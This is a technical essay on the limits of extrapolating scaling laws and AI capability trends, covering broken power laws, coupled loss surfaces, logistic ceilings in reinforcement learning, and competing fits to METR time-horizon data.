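At d/10, the sharp break changes the excess loss by one part in a million, because (1/10)^(1/0.2) is 0.00001 and multiplying by c₁f = 0.1 gives 0.000001. If the excess loss at that scale is 1 nat and each run has noise of 0.01 nats, a laboratory would need about 100 million runs there to reduce the standard error to the size of the effect. The runs would look like an ordinary power law, with no pattern in their residuals.

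Even detecting the effect would not locate the break, because well below d the correction depends on c₁ and d almost entirely through c₁/d^(1/f). For f = 0.2, moving the break 15% further away and doubling its change in slope leaves the correction there nearly the same. At 10 times the original d, however, the original break reduces the excess loss to 32% of what it would be without a break, while the more distant one reduces it to 11%.

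Caballero and colleagues ran into this limit when they trained small models to add four-digit numbers. The error began to fall much faster at about 415 training examples. Although they averaged more than 1,000 training runs at each dataset size, they could forecast the rest of the curve only when the data extended to at least 720 examples. They then removed the noise by simulating data from their fitted formula and fitting the same formula again. The forecast still required data up to 415 examples, almost exactly where the break occurred.

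A gradual break is easier to see coming than a sharp one, but over a narrow range it can look like a slightly different exponent. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) acknowledges that broken power laws often predict reasonably well. It also says that such extrapolations are inherently uncertain, and it considers this a limitation of methods that return only one curve.

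### Model size and data that interact

The Chinchilla surface can also have the wrong form within the range of existing runs. It adds separate terms for model size and data, so a larger model lowers the loss by the same amount however much data it trains on. Kaplan and colleagues had used a formula in which the two interact. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, restore the interaction with one extra exponent, k:

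L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

Setting k = 1 gives the Chinchilla surface. If k is below 1, a larger model helps more when it has more data.

A small calculation shows how much error ignoring the interaction can cause. Let k = 0.4 and E = 1, and let each term in the brackets fall from 1 to 0.1 when the corresponding model or dataset goes from small to large. The loss is 2.32 when both are small and 2.04 when only one is large. Any additive surface that matches these three losses must predict 2.04 + 2.04 − 2.32 = 1.76 when both are large, whatever its exponents. The true loss is 1.53, so the forecast is 15% too high.

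Videau and colleagues looked for the interaction in Farseer, a public collection of 404 runs. Without assuming a formula, they estimated how the benefit of a larger model changes with the amount of data. If the surface were additive, that benefit would not change. Noise alone could make the estimates differ from zero, but they also mostly had the same sign and shrank steadily with scale, which is stronger evidence of an interaction. The estimates indicated that model size and data reinforce each other.

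The researchers then fitted both surfaces to Farseer and to 134 runs of their own, called SK-Grid. The table gives the average percentage error on runs left out of the fit.

| Held-out runs | Farseer, additive | Farseer, coupled | SK-Grid, additive | SK-Grid, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the fitted range | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| More tokens | 1.98 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
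| Larger models and more tokens | 2.46 | 2.31 | 5.17 | 0.70 |

The coupled surface usually forecasts better, often by a factor of two or three. But the two are practically tied on the largest Farseer runs, and the big improvement on the largest SK-Grid runs is based on only three models. When the researchers fitted only the lowest-compute runs, those with either a small model or little data, the additive surface's errors in the last row rose to 9.8% and 14.6%, while the coupled surface's were 1.5% and 1.2%.

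The advantage almost disappears on the original Chinchilla runs, where k is about 0.77, compared with 0.3 to 0.45 on the other two sets. The coupled surface was slightly worse at forecasting for larger models (1.28% against 1.16%) and slightly better at forecasting for more tokens (0.51% against 0.63%). Videau and colleagues suggest that differences in training settings may explain some of this, because badly tuned runs can weaken or distort the measured interaction. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), which proposes another refined surface, likewise found that its variants differed less on large language model datasets than in its other experiments.

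Adding parameters does not always improve the forecast. An earlier nine-parameter formula called Farseer was less accurate than the six-parameter coupled surface in most of the tests, although Videau and colleagues caution that it may simply be harder to fit.

The choice of formula also changes the estimated irreducible loss. On the Farseer runs, the estimate was 0.45 with the additive surface and 0.03 with the coupled one. Refitting on different subsets of the runs moved these values by only about 0.01 and 0.02, much less than the difference between them. Videau and colleagues do not conclude that the irreducible loss is close to zero, because a lower k and a higher irreducible loss both flatten the curve, and none of the runs were large enough to separate the two effects.

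The recommended split between model size and data can differ even more. Fitting the wrong surface distorts A, B, α and β, which determine the optimum. With those four values fixed, the exponent k has no effect on the optimum, because raising the bracket to a power doesn't move its minimum. At 2×10^25 FLOP, the additive fit to Farseer gives an optimum of about 380 tokens per parameter, while the coupled fit and the estimates made without a formula give 20 to 40. This budget is about 5,000 times that of the largest run in the main Farseer grid, so the difference shows how much the recommendation depends on the formula, but not which formula is right. The coupled surface implies that the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with compute on SK-Grid but falls on Farseer.

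### Crossing the simulated and fitted formulas

A recovery test that simulates and fits the same formula cannot reveal any of these errors, because the fitted formula is certain to have the correct form. To reveal them, the test has to generate losses from one formula and fit another. The table compares some of the pairings described so far. The rows for the sharp break and the coupled surface use the worked examples above.

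| Simulated form | Fitted form | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Additive loss surface | Same surface | Correct parameters |
| Additive surface, total parameters | Power law in non-embedding parameters | Exponent of 0.78 instead of 0.51 |
| Power law with a floor | Power law without a floor | Loss 24% too low at x = 1,000,000 |
| Power law whose exponent falls | Power law with a floor | Loss of at least 0.120 instead of 0.045 |
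| Sharp break at d, runs up to d/10 | Power law without a break | Excess loss 3.2 times too high at 10d |
| Coupled surface, k = 0.4 | Additive surface | Loss 15% too high for a large model with much data |

The fourth row is the simulated example from Mlodozeniec and Frei.

A crossed test is most informative when every simulated curve is plausible for the laboratory's actual runs. The experimenter can fit several formulas to those runs, keep the ones that match about equally well, and simulate new losses from each at the same scales and with realistic noise. The experimenter can then fit the laboratory's preferred formula to each simulated dataset to see how far off its forecast would be if another formula were true.

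The comparison should use the forecast loss or the recommended allocation instead of the parameters. An additive fit to a coupled surface returns a value for A, but there is no true value to compare it with, because the A inside the coupled surface's brackets is a different parameter. Zhao and Ren simulate small runs and draw a 90% band around the forecast, but they state that the band assumes a known floor and a power law. A crossed test should also measure how often such a band contains the true loss when those assumptions fail.

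Patterns in the residuals can suggest which formulas to include. The additive surface had an R² of at least 0.992 within the real grids, but it erred in opposite directions at different corners, which is the pattern a missing interaction produces. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that the mixture of training data or a fault in the optimisation can also produce a systematic pattern, so a pattern alone does not identify the right formula.

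The test should also do the reverse and fit a flexible formula to data simulated from a simple curve. The broken power law's poor results on Caltech101 show that a more flexible formula can lose accuracy on real data. Fitting it to data simulated from a plain power law would measure how much of that loss comes from the extra parameters alone. However, simulations cannot rule out a sharp break beyond the data, because curves with and without the break would give the same results in small runs.

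## Estimating a ceiling before a curve flattens

The ceiling of a saturating curve, like a sharp break, can lie far beyond the data, and choosing the right formula does not help much. Even an analyst who knows that a score follows a logistic curve may have almost no information about where it will level off, because the early part of the curve looks nearly the same whatever its ceiling. The irreducible loss, the level that a loss curve approaches as it flattens, is hard to estimate for a similar reason.

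### Why early growth says little about the ceiling

A logistic that grows over time t has the formula

y = K/(1 + e^(−r(t−m)))

K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and m is the midpoint, the time when y reaches half of K. Long before the midpoint, the exponential in the denominator is much larger than 1, so y is close to

z = K·e^(−rm)·e^(rt)

Early on, a logistic curve y with ceiling K grows almost like an exponential z. The two are related by y = z/(1 + z/K), so the logistic falls short of the exponential by a fraction, 1 − y/z, that equals y/K. At 5% of the ceiling the shortfall is 5%, so 5% noise in a single observation can hide it.

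The ceiling K and the midpoint m affect z only through the product K·e^(−rm), so doubling the ceiling and delaying the midpoint by (ln 2)/r leaves z unchanged. When z reaches 10, a logistic with a ceiling of 100 has reached 9.1 and one with a ceiling of 200 has reached 9.5. Early data can therefore determine the growth rate r and this product, but not the ceiling and the midpoint separately.

The growth rate is also unknown, which makes the ceiling even harder to estimate. While the logistic rises from 1.2% to 10% of its ceiling, an exponential with a growth rate 4% lower than r stays within 1.2% of it. With 5% noise, an analyst would need about 200 evenly spaced observations to distinguish the curves by two standard errors.

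Biologists and epidemiologists have found the same problem in their growth models. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) concludes that the ceiling of a logistic curve is not identifiable from early data. It tests this on 22 simulated early observations using a profile likelihood, which fixes one parameter at a series of values, refits the others each time and measures how much the fit worsens. Observing more of the curve helps only gradually. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), the ceiling was identifiable in principle from simulated data covering the early and middle parts of a logistic curve, but its confidence region was extremely wide.

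As with loss curves, a close fit to data from before the curve flattens does not show that the estimated ceiling is accurate. Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem reach the same conclusion about epidemics in *Limits of Predicting Epidemic Outbreaks*, regardless of the forecasting algorithm. They simulated a logistic outbreak 10,000 times with random errors that had a variance of only one millionth.

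### One logistic observed to 10%, 50% and 80% of its ceiling

A small calculation illustrates how quickly the uncertainty shrinks. The true ceiling is 100, and the analyst has three observations equally spaced in time. The true value is 1.22 at the first observation and 10, 50 or 80 at the last.

The reciprocal of a logistic falls exponentially towards 1/K. If the reciprocals of the three observations are p, q and s, the logistic that passes through all of them therefore has

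1/K = (ps − q²)/(p + s − 2q)

When the last observation is 10, the true values are 1.22, 3.57 and 10, with reciprocals of 0.82, 0.28 and 0.10. The formula gives 1/K = 0.0036/0.36 = 0.01, so K = 100, the correct value.

Now suppose each observation is either 5% too high or 5% too low. The table lists the fitted ceiling for each of the eight possible combinations of errors, from lowest to highest.

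| Last true value | Middle true value | Fitted ceilings (true ceiling 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.57 | 22, 32, 38, 95, 105, none, none, none |
| 50 | 10 | 76, 83, 94, 95, 105, 110, 125, 155 |
| 80 | 18.2 | 90, 92, 95, 98, 102, 105, 110, 114 |

"None" means the formula gives a negative value for 1/K. If the errors are high, low and high, for instance, the analyst observes 1.28, 3.39 and 10.5. The value grows by a factor of 2.65 and then 3.09, which is faster than exponential growth, so no logistic passes through the points. A program that searches for the best logistic will keep raising the ceiling until it reaches a limit set by the user.

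Data up to 10% of the ceiling rule out very low ceilings, since even the lowest estimate is about twice the last observation, but they set no upper limit. With data up to 50%, every combination gives a finite ceiling, although the highest estimate is twice the lowest. With data up to 80%, all the estimates are within 14% of the true ceiling.

A small error in the estimated growth rate also accompanies a large error in the estimated ceiling. In the middle row, the highest ceiling estimate, 155, comes with a growth rate 6% too low, and the lowest, 76, comes with one 6% too high.

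### The simulation study by Debecker and Modis

The forecasters Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis began fitting S-curves to computer sales in the 1980s and went on to measure the uncertainties in such fits. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) describes about 35,000 fits to simulated data with different amounts of noise and lengths of observed period. Its tables give the uncertainty in the ceiling, growth rate and midpoint. The study's rule of thumb is that data covering at least half of the curve, with a precision better than 10% at each point, determine the ceiling to within 20% at 90% confidence.

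Later accounts of the rule differ. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, cites 40,000 fits and 95% confidence. Debecker and Modis (2020), in *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19*, return to 90% for curves fitted up to about their midpoint. The difference is small in practice. If the errors are normally distributed, a ±20% range implies a standard error of 12% at 90% confidence and 10% at 95%.

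A more serious limitation is that the rule leaves out the number of observations. Suppose observations are evenly spaced from 1.2% to 50% of the ceiling and have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10%. With nine observations, the usual linear approximation for least squares on the logarithms gives a standard error of about 32% for the ceiling. Reaching the rule's 20% at 90% confidence would take roughly 90 observations. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that someone with a dozen benchmark results should not rely on the rule.

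Modis also warns that fitting programs tend to return ceilings that are too low. To compensate, he fits the data several times with different weights and keeps the highest ceiling that seems reasonable. Even so, his forecast for American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. Golden and Zantek reported the failure, and Modis replied that 18% was within the expected error.

The three-point calculation suggests one way such a bias could arise. If an analyst discards the first-row fits that have no ceiling, the remaining five estimates average 58, well below the true 100. In the second row, where every fit has a ceiling, the average is about 105. The direction of the bias depends on the data and on how the analyst treats failed fits, and always choosing the highest estimate could overcorrect.

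The uncertainty is much greater when the data cover only the first 20% of the curve. In Debecker and Modis's simulations of this case, lowering the fitted growth rate from 1.1 to 1.0 can go with a doubling of the fitted ceiling. They cite this correlation to support their argument that slowing an epidemic can increase the final number of infections. But the correlation arises among noisy fits to early data, so it describes estimation errors and is not evidence that slower growth causes a higher ceiling.

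### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts many problems and training reinforces the behaviour that earns a reward, such as a correct answer. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how the benefit grows with compute. They fitted the share of correct answers, R, with the formula

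R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, B sets the steepness, C is compute, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of compute. The researchers measured R every 100 training steps on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each.

They fitted the first part of a run, usually leaving out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, and compared the extended curve with the rest of the run. The predictions followed the later results closely. The table also includes the share of the total gain that each fitted curve had reached, calculated from the published values of C_mid and B. For the run with an eight-billion-parameter model, C_mid is 10,909 and B is 1.70, so the share at 50,000 GPU-hours is 1/(1 + (10,909/50,000)^1.70), or 93%.

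| Run | End of fitted data (GPU-hours) | End of forecast (GPU-hours) | Share of gain at end of fitted data | Share at end of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight billion parameters, largest run | 50,000 | 100,000 | 93% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 16,000 | 45,000 | 90% | 98% |
| Eight billion parameters, smaller batches | 8,000 | 16,000 | 90% | 97% |

The forecasts therefore began after most of the improvement had happened. In the largest run, the fitted ceiling was 0.645, so the predicted rise between 50,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours was at most about 0.03. The result supports the formula near the top of the curve, but it does not show that anyone could have estimated the ceiling when the curve was half complete.

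An illustrative calculation suggests that the standard error for the ceiling would be more than 25 times as large if the data ended at the midpoint instead of at 50,000 GPU-hours. The calculation uses the fitted curve and the spacing of evaluations in the largest run, and it assumes that R₀ is known and that every evaluation has independent noise of the same size. Under a linear approximation, the standard error is about 21 times the noise when the data end at the midpoint and about 0.8 times the noise when they end at 50,000 GPU-hours.

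Khatri and colleagues give an error margin of 0.02 for the ceiling, after finding that the fitted ceilings of three independent runs with the same settings varied by at most 0.015 in either direction. This margin covers variation between similar runs in which most of the gain is visible. It may be too small for their first comparisons of training methods, in which many runs lasted only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. With the midpoint and steepness in the last row of the table, a run of that length would have reached 65% to 70% of its gain.

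The estimated ceiling also depends on the formula. A power law that approaches a ceiling, R = A − D/C^B, has the same form as the sigmoid at high compute. Fitted to the largest run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law gave a ceiling of 1.0 and the sigmoid gave 0.645. Leaving out the data before 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's estimate to 0.74 and left the sigmoid's unchanged. This is good evidence for preferring the sigmoid in this run, where the later data did level off near 0.65, but stability alone does not show that an estimate is correct.

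Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that the ceiling cannot be identified reliably without runs long enough to reach saturation. They trained chess models with up to one billion parameters and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles. For most of their analysis, they replaced the sigmoid with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, so that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score. They estimated ceilings only for ten runs of a model with 20 million parameters. Larger models would have needed about ten times more reinforcement-learning compute per run.

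A straight line fits well near a sigmoid's midpoint because the curve hardly bends there. Between 30% and 70% of the total gain, a line with the same slope at the midpoint differs from the sigmoid by at most 1.2% of the gain. With B = 1.70, this range spans a 2.7-fold increase in compute. One doubling of compute past the 70% point, the line predicts 101% of the gain and the sigmoid 88%, so continuing a run through the bend can show which fits better. Shen and colleagues warn that their straight line is a local approximation and does not mean that scores can improve without limit.

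*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the two formulas on real runs, and both had an average R² above 0.99 on the fitted data. Forecasts were reliable up to twice the fitted compute in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning. When formulas with and without a ceiling fit equally well, the fitted data cannot show where the ceiling is. Researchers face a similar choice between sigmoid and exponential fits to AI time horizons.

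Longer forecasts would be a stronger test. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) checks its predictions at 10 to 100 times the fitted compute, compared with two to three times for Khatri and colleagues. It studies agents in settings such as the game environment Craftax, where the best results for a given compute budget did not follow a single log-linear law throughout training. Its results may not carry over to language models.

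### When a bound or a prior decides the answer

A fitting program has to limit the values it tries. Khatri and colleagues searched over ceilings from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005, and over midpoints from 100 to 40,000 GPU-hours, fitting B for each pair. The estimate of 0.645 for their largest run is well inside the range of ceilings searched, so the limits probably had little effect on it. With a shorter run, the same search could not have returned a ceiling above 0.800, even if the data supported much higher values.

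In the three-point example, an upper limit of 200 would turn the three missing ceilings in the first row into estimates of 200, and a limit of 1,000 would make them 1,000. A simple check is to widen the range and fit again. If the estimated ceiling moves with the limit, the limit is determining the estimate rather than the data.

Dropping observations is a different check, which tests whether an estimate depends on a few data points. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fitted the same sigmoid to the share of training problems a model had solved. Randomly removing half of the data changed the fitted ceiling by only 1.1%. However, a formula or limit that pushes every fit towards the same wrong ceiling would also produce stable estimates. The paper notes that the true ceilings are unobservable, and it uses the fitted ones to supplement long runs, not replace them.

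A Bayesian analysis replaces the hard limit with a prior, a statement of how plausible each ceiling is before the analyst sees the data. Suppose the data exclude ceilings below 30 but fit every higher ceiling equally well. If the prior makes all values up to 200 equally likely, the median estimate is 115. Extending the prior to 1,000 raises the median to 515 with the same data. If the prior is instead uniform on a logarithmic scale, the medians for those two ranges are 77 and 173.

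The ceiling on a score cannot be higher than 100%, but it may be far lower. In the largest run by Khatri and colleagues, scores levelled off at about 65%. Earlier runs that levelled off could provide a more informative prior. The ceilings in the ten small chess runs ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, and Shen and colleagues found that a linear relationship with the loss before reinforcement learning explained 90% of the variance in these ceilings. A laboratory could use such a relationship to predict the ceiling of a similar new run. Applying it to much larger models would be another extrapolation, and none of the larger chess models trained for long enough to test it.

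## Trends in AI capability: exponential, accelerating or levelling off

Forecasts of what the best AI systems will do in a few years face the same difficulty as early estimates of a ceiling. Different researchers have fitted curves to much the same published results and reported steady exponential growth, an acceleration in 2024 or a coming plateau. They may disagree because they used different fitting methods, because the data are consistent with all three shapes, or because the real trend has a shape that none of them fitted.

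### How capability trends differ from loss curves

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives each system software tasks of known length for humans and estimates its time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. The analysis has two steps:

1. For each AI system, fit the success rate on a task as p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). Here t is the time a skilled human needs, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
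2. Fit a straight line to ln h against the system's release date. A straight line in ln h means that the horizon itself grows exponentially.

The trend in capability over time rests on few data points, 15 in one of the analyses below, because researchers can train more small models to get a clearer loss curve but can't add leading models to past years. Release date is also a weaker predictor than compute. It is a proxy for spending, hardware and new training methods, any of which can speed up or stall without any sign in the earlier data.

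Analysts usually keep only the models that led the field when they came out, which can distort the trend. If five equally capable models each have an independent measurement error of about 40%, the highest-scoring one will typically appear to have 1.5 times its true horizon. More frequent releases can therefore look like faster progress. Errors that all models share because they attempt the same tasks do not have this effect.

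The tests also contain too few difficult tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which take a human at least eight hours. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Within weeks, METR's progress report for February 2026 described the new suite as nearly saturated.

### A simulated acceleration

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around saturation by combining many tests. They model the score of AI system m on benchmark b as

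score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ is the logistic function

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The formula was fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Among leading models, capability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

By their conversion to METR's scale, gaining 0.55 units in a year multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, so it doubles about every four months. Linear growth in capability therefore means exponential growth in the time horizon, and accelerating growth in capability means the time horizon grows faster than exponentially.

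Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their method would detect such an acceleration. The settings below include example values from their appendix.

1. Let capability rise in a straight line until a known date, such as the start of 2027, and then rise two, four or eight times as fast.
2. Place 600 models at random dates over ten years, and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to their capabilities. Create 30 benchmarks whose difficulty keeps rising at the original rate.
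3. Score each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and keep only scores between 5% and 95%.
4. Estimate the capabilities from the scores. Then fit two joined straight lines to the leading models, estimating the date of the break as well as both slopes.
5. Report an acceleration if the ratio of the second slope to the first exceeds a threshold.

In some simulations every model accelerated. In others only a minority did, which the main text puts at 25% and the appendix at 10%.

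The method detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months when noise was at baseline and all models accelerated. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when a minority did. Noise had a much larger effect, and raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

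The method also reported accelerations in simulated data that contained none. This happened 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the period observed. Even if the method detected every real acceleration, a positive result would multiply the odds of one by only about 2.6 (1/0.38), which would raise an estimated 20% chance to about 40%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

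The quick detections and the false alarms probably have the same cause. Soon after a break, the second slope depends on only a few leading models, so noise can easily make it steep. The threshold is also a problem, because Ho and colleagues set it at a ratio of 2 for the historical data, which is exactly the ratio for a true doubling. Even with plentiful data, an unbiased estimate of a true doubling would fall below the threshold about half the time.

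Real data may also be noisier than the simulated data. The simulated noise of 0.05 equals about one month of progress at 0.55 units a year, but in the paper's table, GPT-4.5 scores 0.19 below o1, an earlier model from the same company. The printed formula for simulated capability adds noise only before the break. If the code did the same, the simulated acceleration was easier to detect than a real one would be.

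### The break in April 2024

The method placed a break in the historical data at April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 units a year after it. The ratio of the two rates, 1.95, is just below the paper's threshold for a detected acceleration.

Ho and colleagues point out that METR had found a similar acceleration in the same year, when the doubling time of the time horizon appeared to fall from seven months to four, a factor of 1.75. The two results support each other less than they seem to, because both series track many of the same models. If a few strong models came out in late 2024 by chance, both series would appear to accelerate.

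A fit with one break always returns a break date, even if progress sped up gradually. If the yearly rate rose steadily from 0.18 to 0.86 units, with no break, the best pair of joined lines through evenly spaced data would have slopes of 0.35 and 0.69, almost exactly those in the paper, and would meet at the midpoint of the data. Ho and colleagues' main analysis starts in 2023 and its newest models date from late 2025, so the midpoint is around the middle of 2024, a few months from the fitted date.

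The April 2024 result therefore does not show that anything in particular happened that month. Ho and colleagues consider reasoning models (systems trained to work through a problem at length before answering) the likely reason for faster progress, but the first of these appeared several months later. If the change was sudden, the best forecast is that the new rate continues. If progress accelerated steadily instead, the rate would already have reached 0.86 by the end of the data and would keep rising.

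The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a November 2026 report by METR on AI research inside Anthropic. METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the method of Ho and colleagues.

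This interval excludes an unchanged rate, so it is stronger evidence than a ratio alone, but it assumes that the trend consists of two slopes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate before and after. He argues that the unreleased models in METR's report rule this out. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The choice of models can therefore determine whether a series appears to show one jump or a lasting acceleration.

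### An exponential and a sigmoid through the same models

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as an exponential. They took the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and compared two curves, where d is the release date:

- METR's exponential: h = e^(β₀ + β₁d)
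- their sigmoid: h = γ/(1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

The sigmoid levels off at γ. Its fitted inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. METR had also considered a sigmoid but reported an inflection point far in the future.

METR's main argument for the exponential was its R² of 0.98, which is weaker evidence than it seems. If horizons doubled every seven months at first but followed a logistic with its inflection on 6 June 2025, a straight line fitted to their logarithms at the release dates of the same 15 models would have an R² of 0.99. The early models span such a wide range of horizons that a slowdown at the end hardly affects R².

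Ge and colleagues' evidence for the sigmoid is also weak, because they compared the curves on a measure that the sigmoid was fitted to minimise and METR's exponential was not. This measure was the mean squared error in the horizon itself, which was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for the exponential. METR instead minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, ln h. Measuring errors in minutes gives far more weight to recent models, because their horizons are the longest, and a single error of 71 minutes on one of them would account for the exponential's entire mean squared error.

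The paper contains evidence of how much the fitting objective matters. Ge and colleagues also fitted a more flexible exponential model, which reduces to METR's curve if its second component contributes nothing. It therefore could not do worse than METR's curve if both were fitted to the same objective. But they fitted it to the success or failure of individual attempts, and its mean squared error was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's exponential. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the models optimise different losses. They also note that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

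They prefer to explain overall capability as the product of two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for reasoning. They prove that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids first grows exponentially, then more slowly as each component flattens, and finally levels off. Continued growth would need a new component as important as reasoning. They estimate that the inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the base model and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

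Later measurements count heavily against the single sigmoid. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. Leading models had horizons of roughly two hours at the fitted inflection in mid-2025, so the curve would level off at about four hours. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) gives 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although the interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. METR had changed its task suite, so the comparison is not exact, but the gap between 12 hours and the four-hour ceiling is large.

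The exponential with a seven-month doubling time was also too low. Starting from two hours in June 2025, it gives about 4.4 hours for February 2026, while a four-month doubling time gives eight hours. The failed forecast therefore rules out one early plateau, but it doesn't confirm steady growth at the old rate. The two-component model is harder to test because its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026.

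*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest evidence on public models, published in November 2026. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

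These results count against a general plateau in mid-2026. They also suggest that different capabilities may follow different trends, in which case any single curve for "AI capability" would be the wrong formula. Naam raises a related objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reporting that time horizons at 80% success on real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

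### Four trends with nearly equal scores

The statistician Jonas Moss compared the curves more evenly in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), fitting all his trends to the same task results with the same likelihood. His model estimates an ability for each AI system and a difficulty for each task, and only the formula for ability over time changes from one trend to another. Ability is on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line again means that the time horizon grows exponentially.

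The four trends had nearly the same predictive score on left-out observations, differing by at most about six points. Their average forecasts for when the 50% time horizon will reach two levels differed much more:

| Trend in ability | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
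| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

These data therefore do not show which trend is correct, just as many sets of training runs do not show which loss curve is correct. Even if one curve had scored clearly better than the others, that might not have settled the question, because leaving out individual observations mostly tests how well a curve fills gaps in the observed period.

A member of METR's staff replied that the data back to 2019 would favour a straight line or a slightly faster power law. Moss added the older results and found that the scores differed by only about three points. He also found a kink in the longer series that a single smooth curve did not fit well. Adding older data may therefore create a second problem, which is that none of the four formulas matches the trend.

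### How the horizon estimates affect the trend

Every trend analysis above treats the horizons, or the human task times behind them, as known. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) shows how much the newest horizons depend on the first step of the analysis. The post was published after a mistake that had made the fitted success curves too shallow was corrected. The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

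The shape of the success curve remains a source of uncertainty. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail them. A few such failures flatten the curve, which raises the 50% horizon of a system near the limit of the task suite. Counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 9.

Errors in the human times also make systems that complete the longest tasks look too capable, because the lengths listed for those tasks probably include many overestimates. METR estimates that 80% of its guesses at a task's length are within a factor of four of the true value. To gauge the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a suite with no noise, a method called SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). METR considers the result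 very uncertain.

The table shows these alternatives for Opus 4.6. The last column is illustrative and assumes that the leading model a year earlier had a horizon of exactly one hour.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 h 59 min | 3.3 months |
| Perfect success below 15 minutes | 9 h | 3.8 months |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 4.1 months |
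| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 4.2 months |
| Private tasks and correction for noise | 5 h 20 min | 5.0 months |

These choices change the newest horizons most, so they affect the shape of the trend as well as its level. An analyst could see an acceleration using the first row but none using the last. METR nevertheless considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

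The long-run slope is more stable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the slope unchanged. METR may have had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks, which could bias the slope, but this remains untested.

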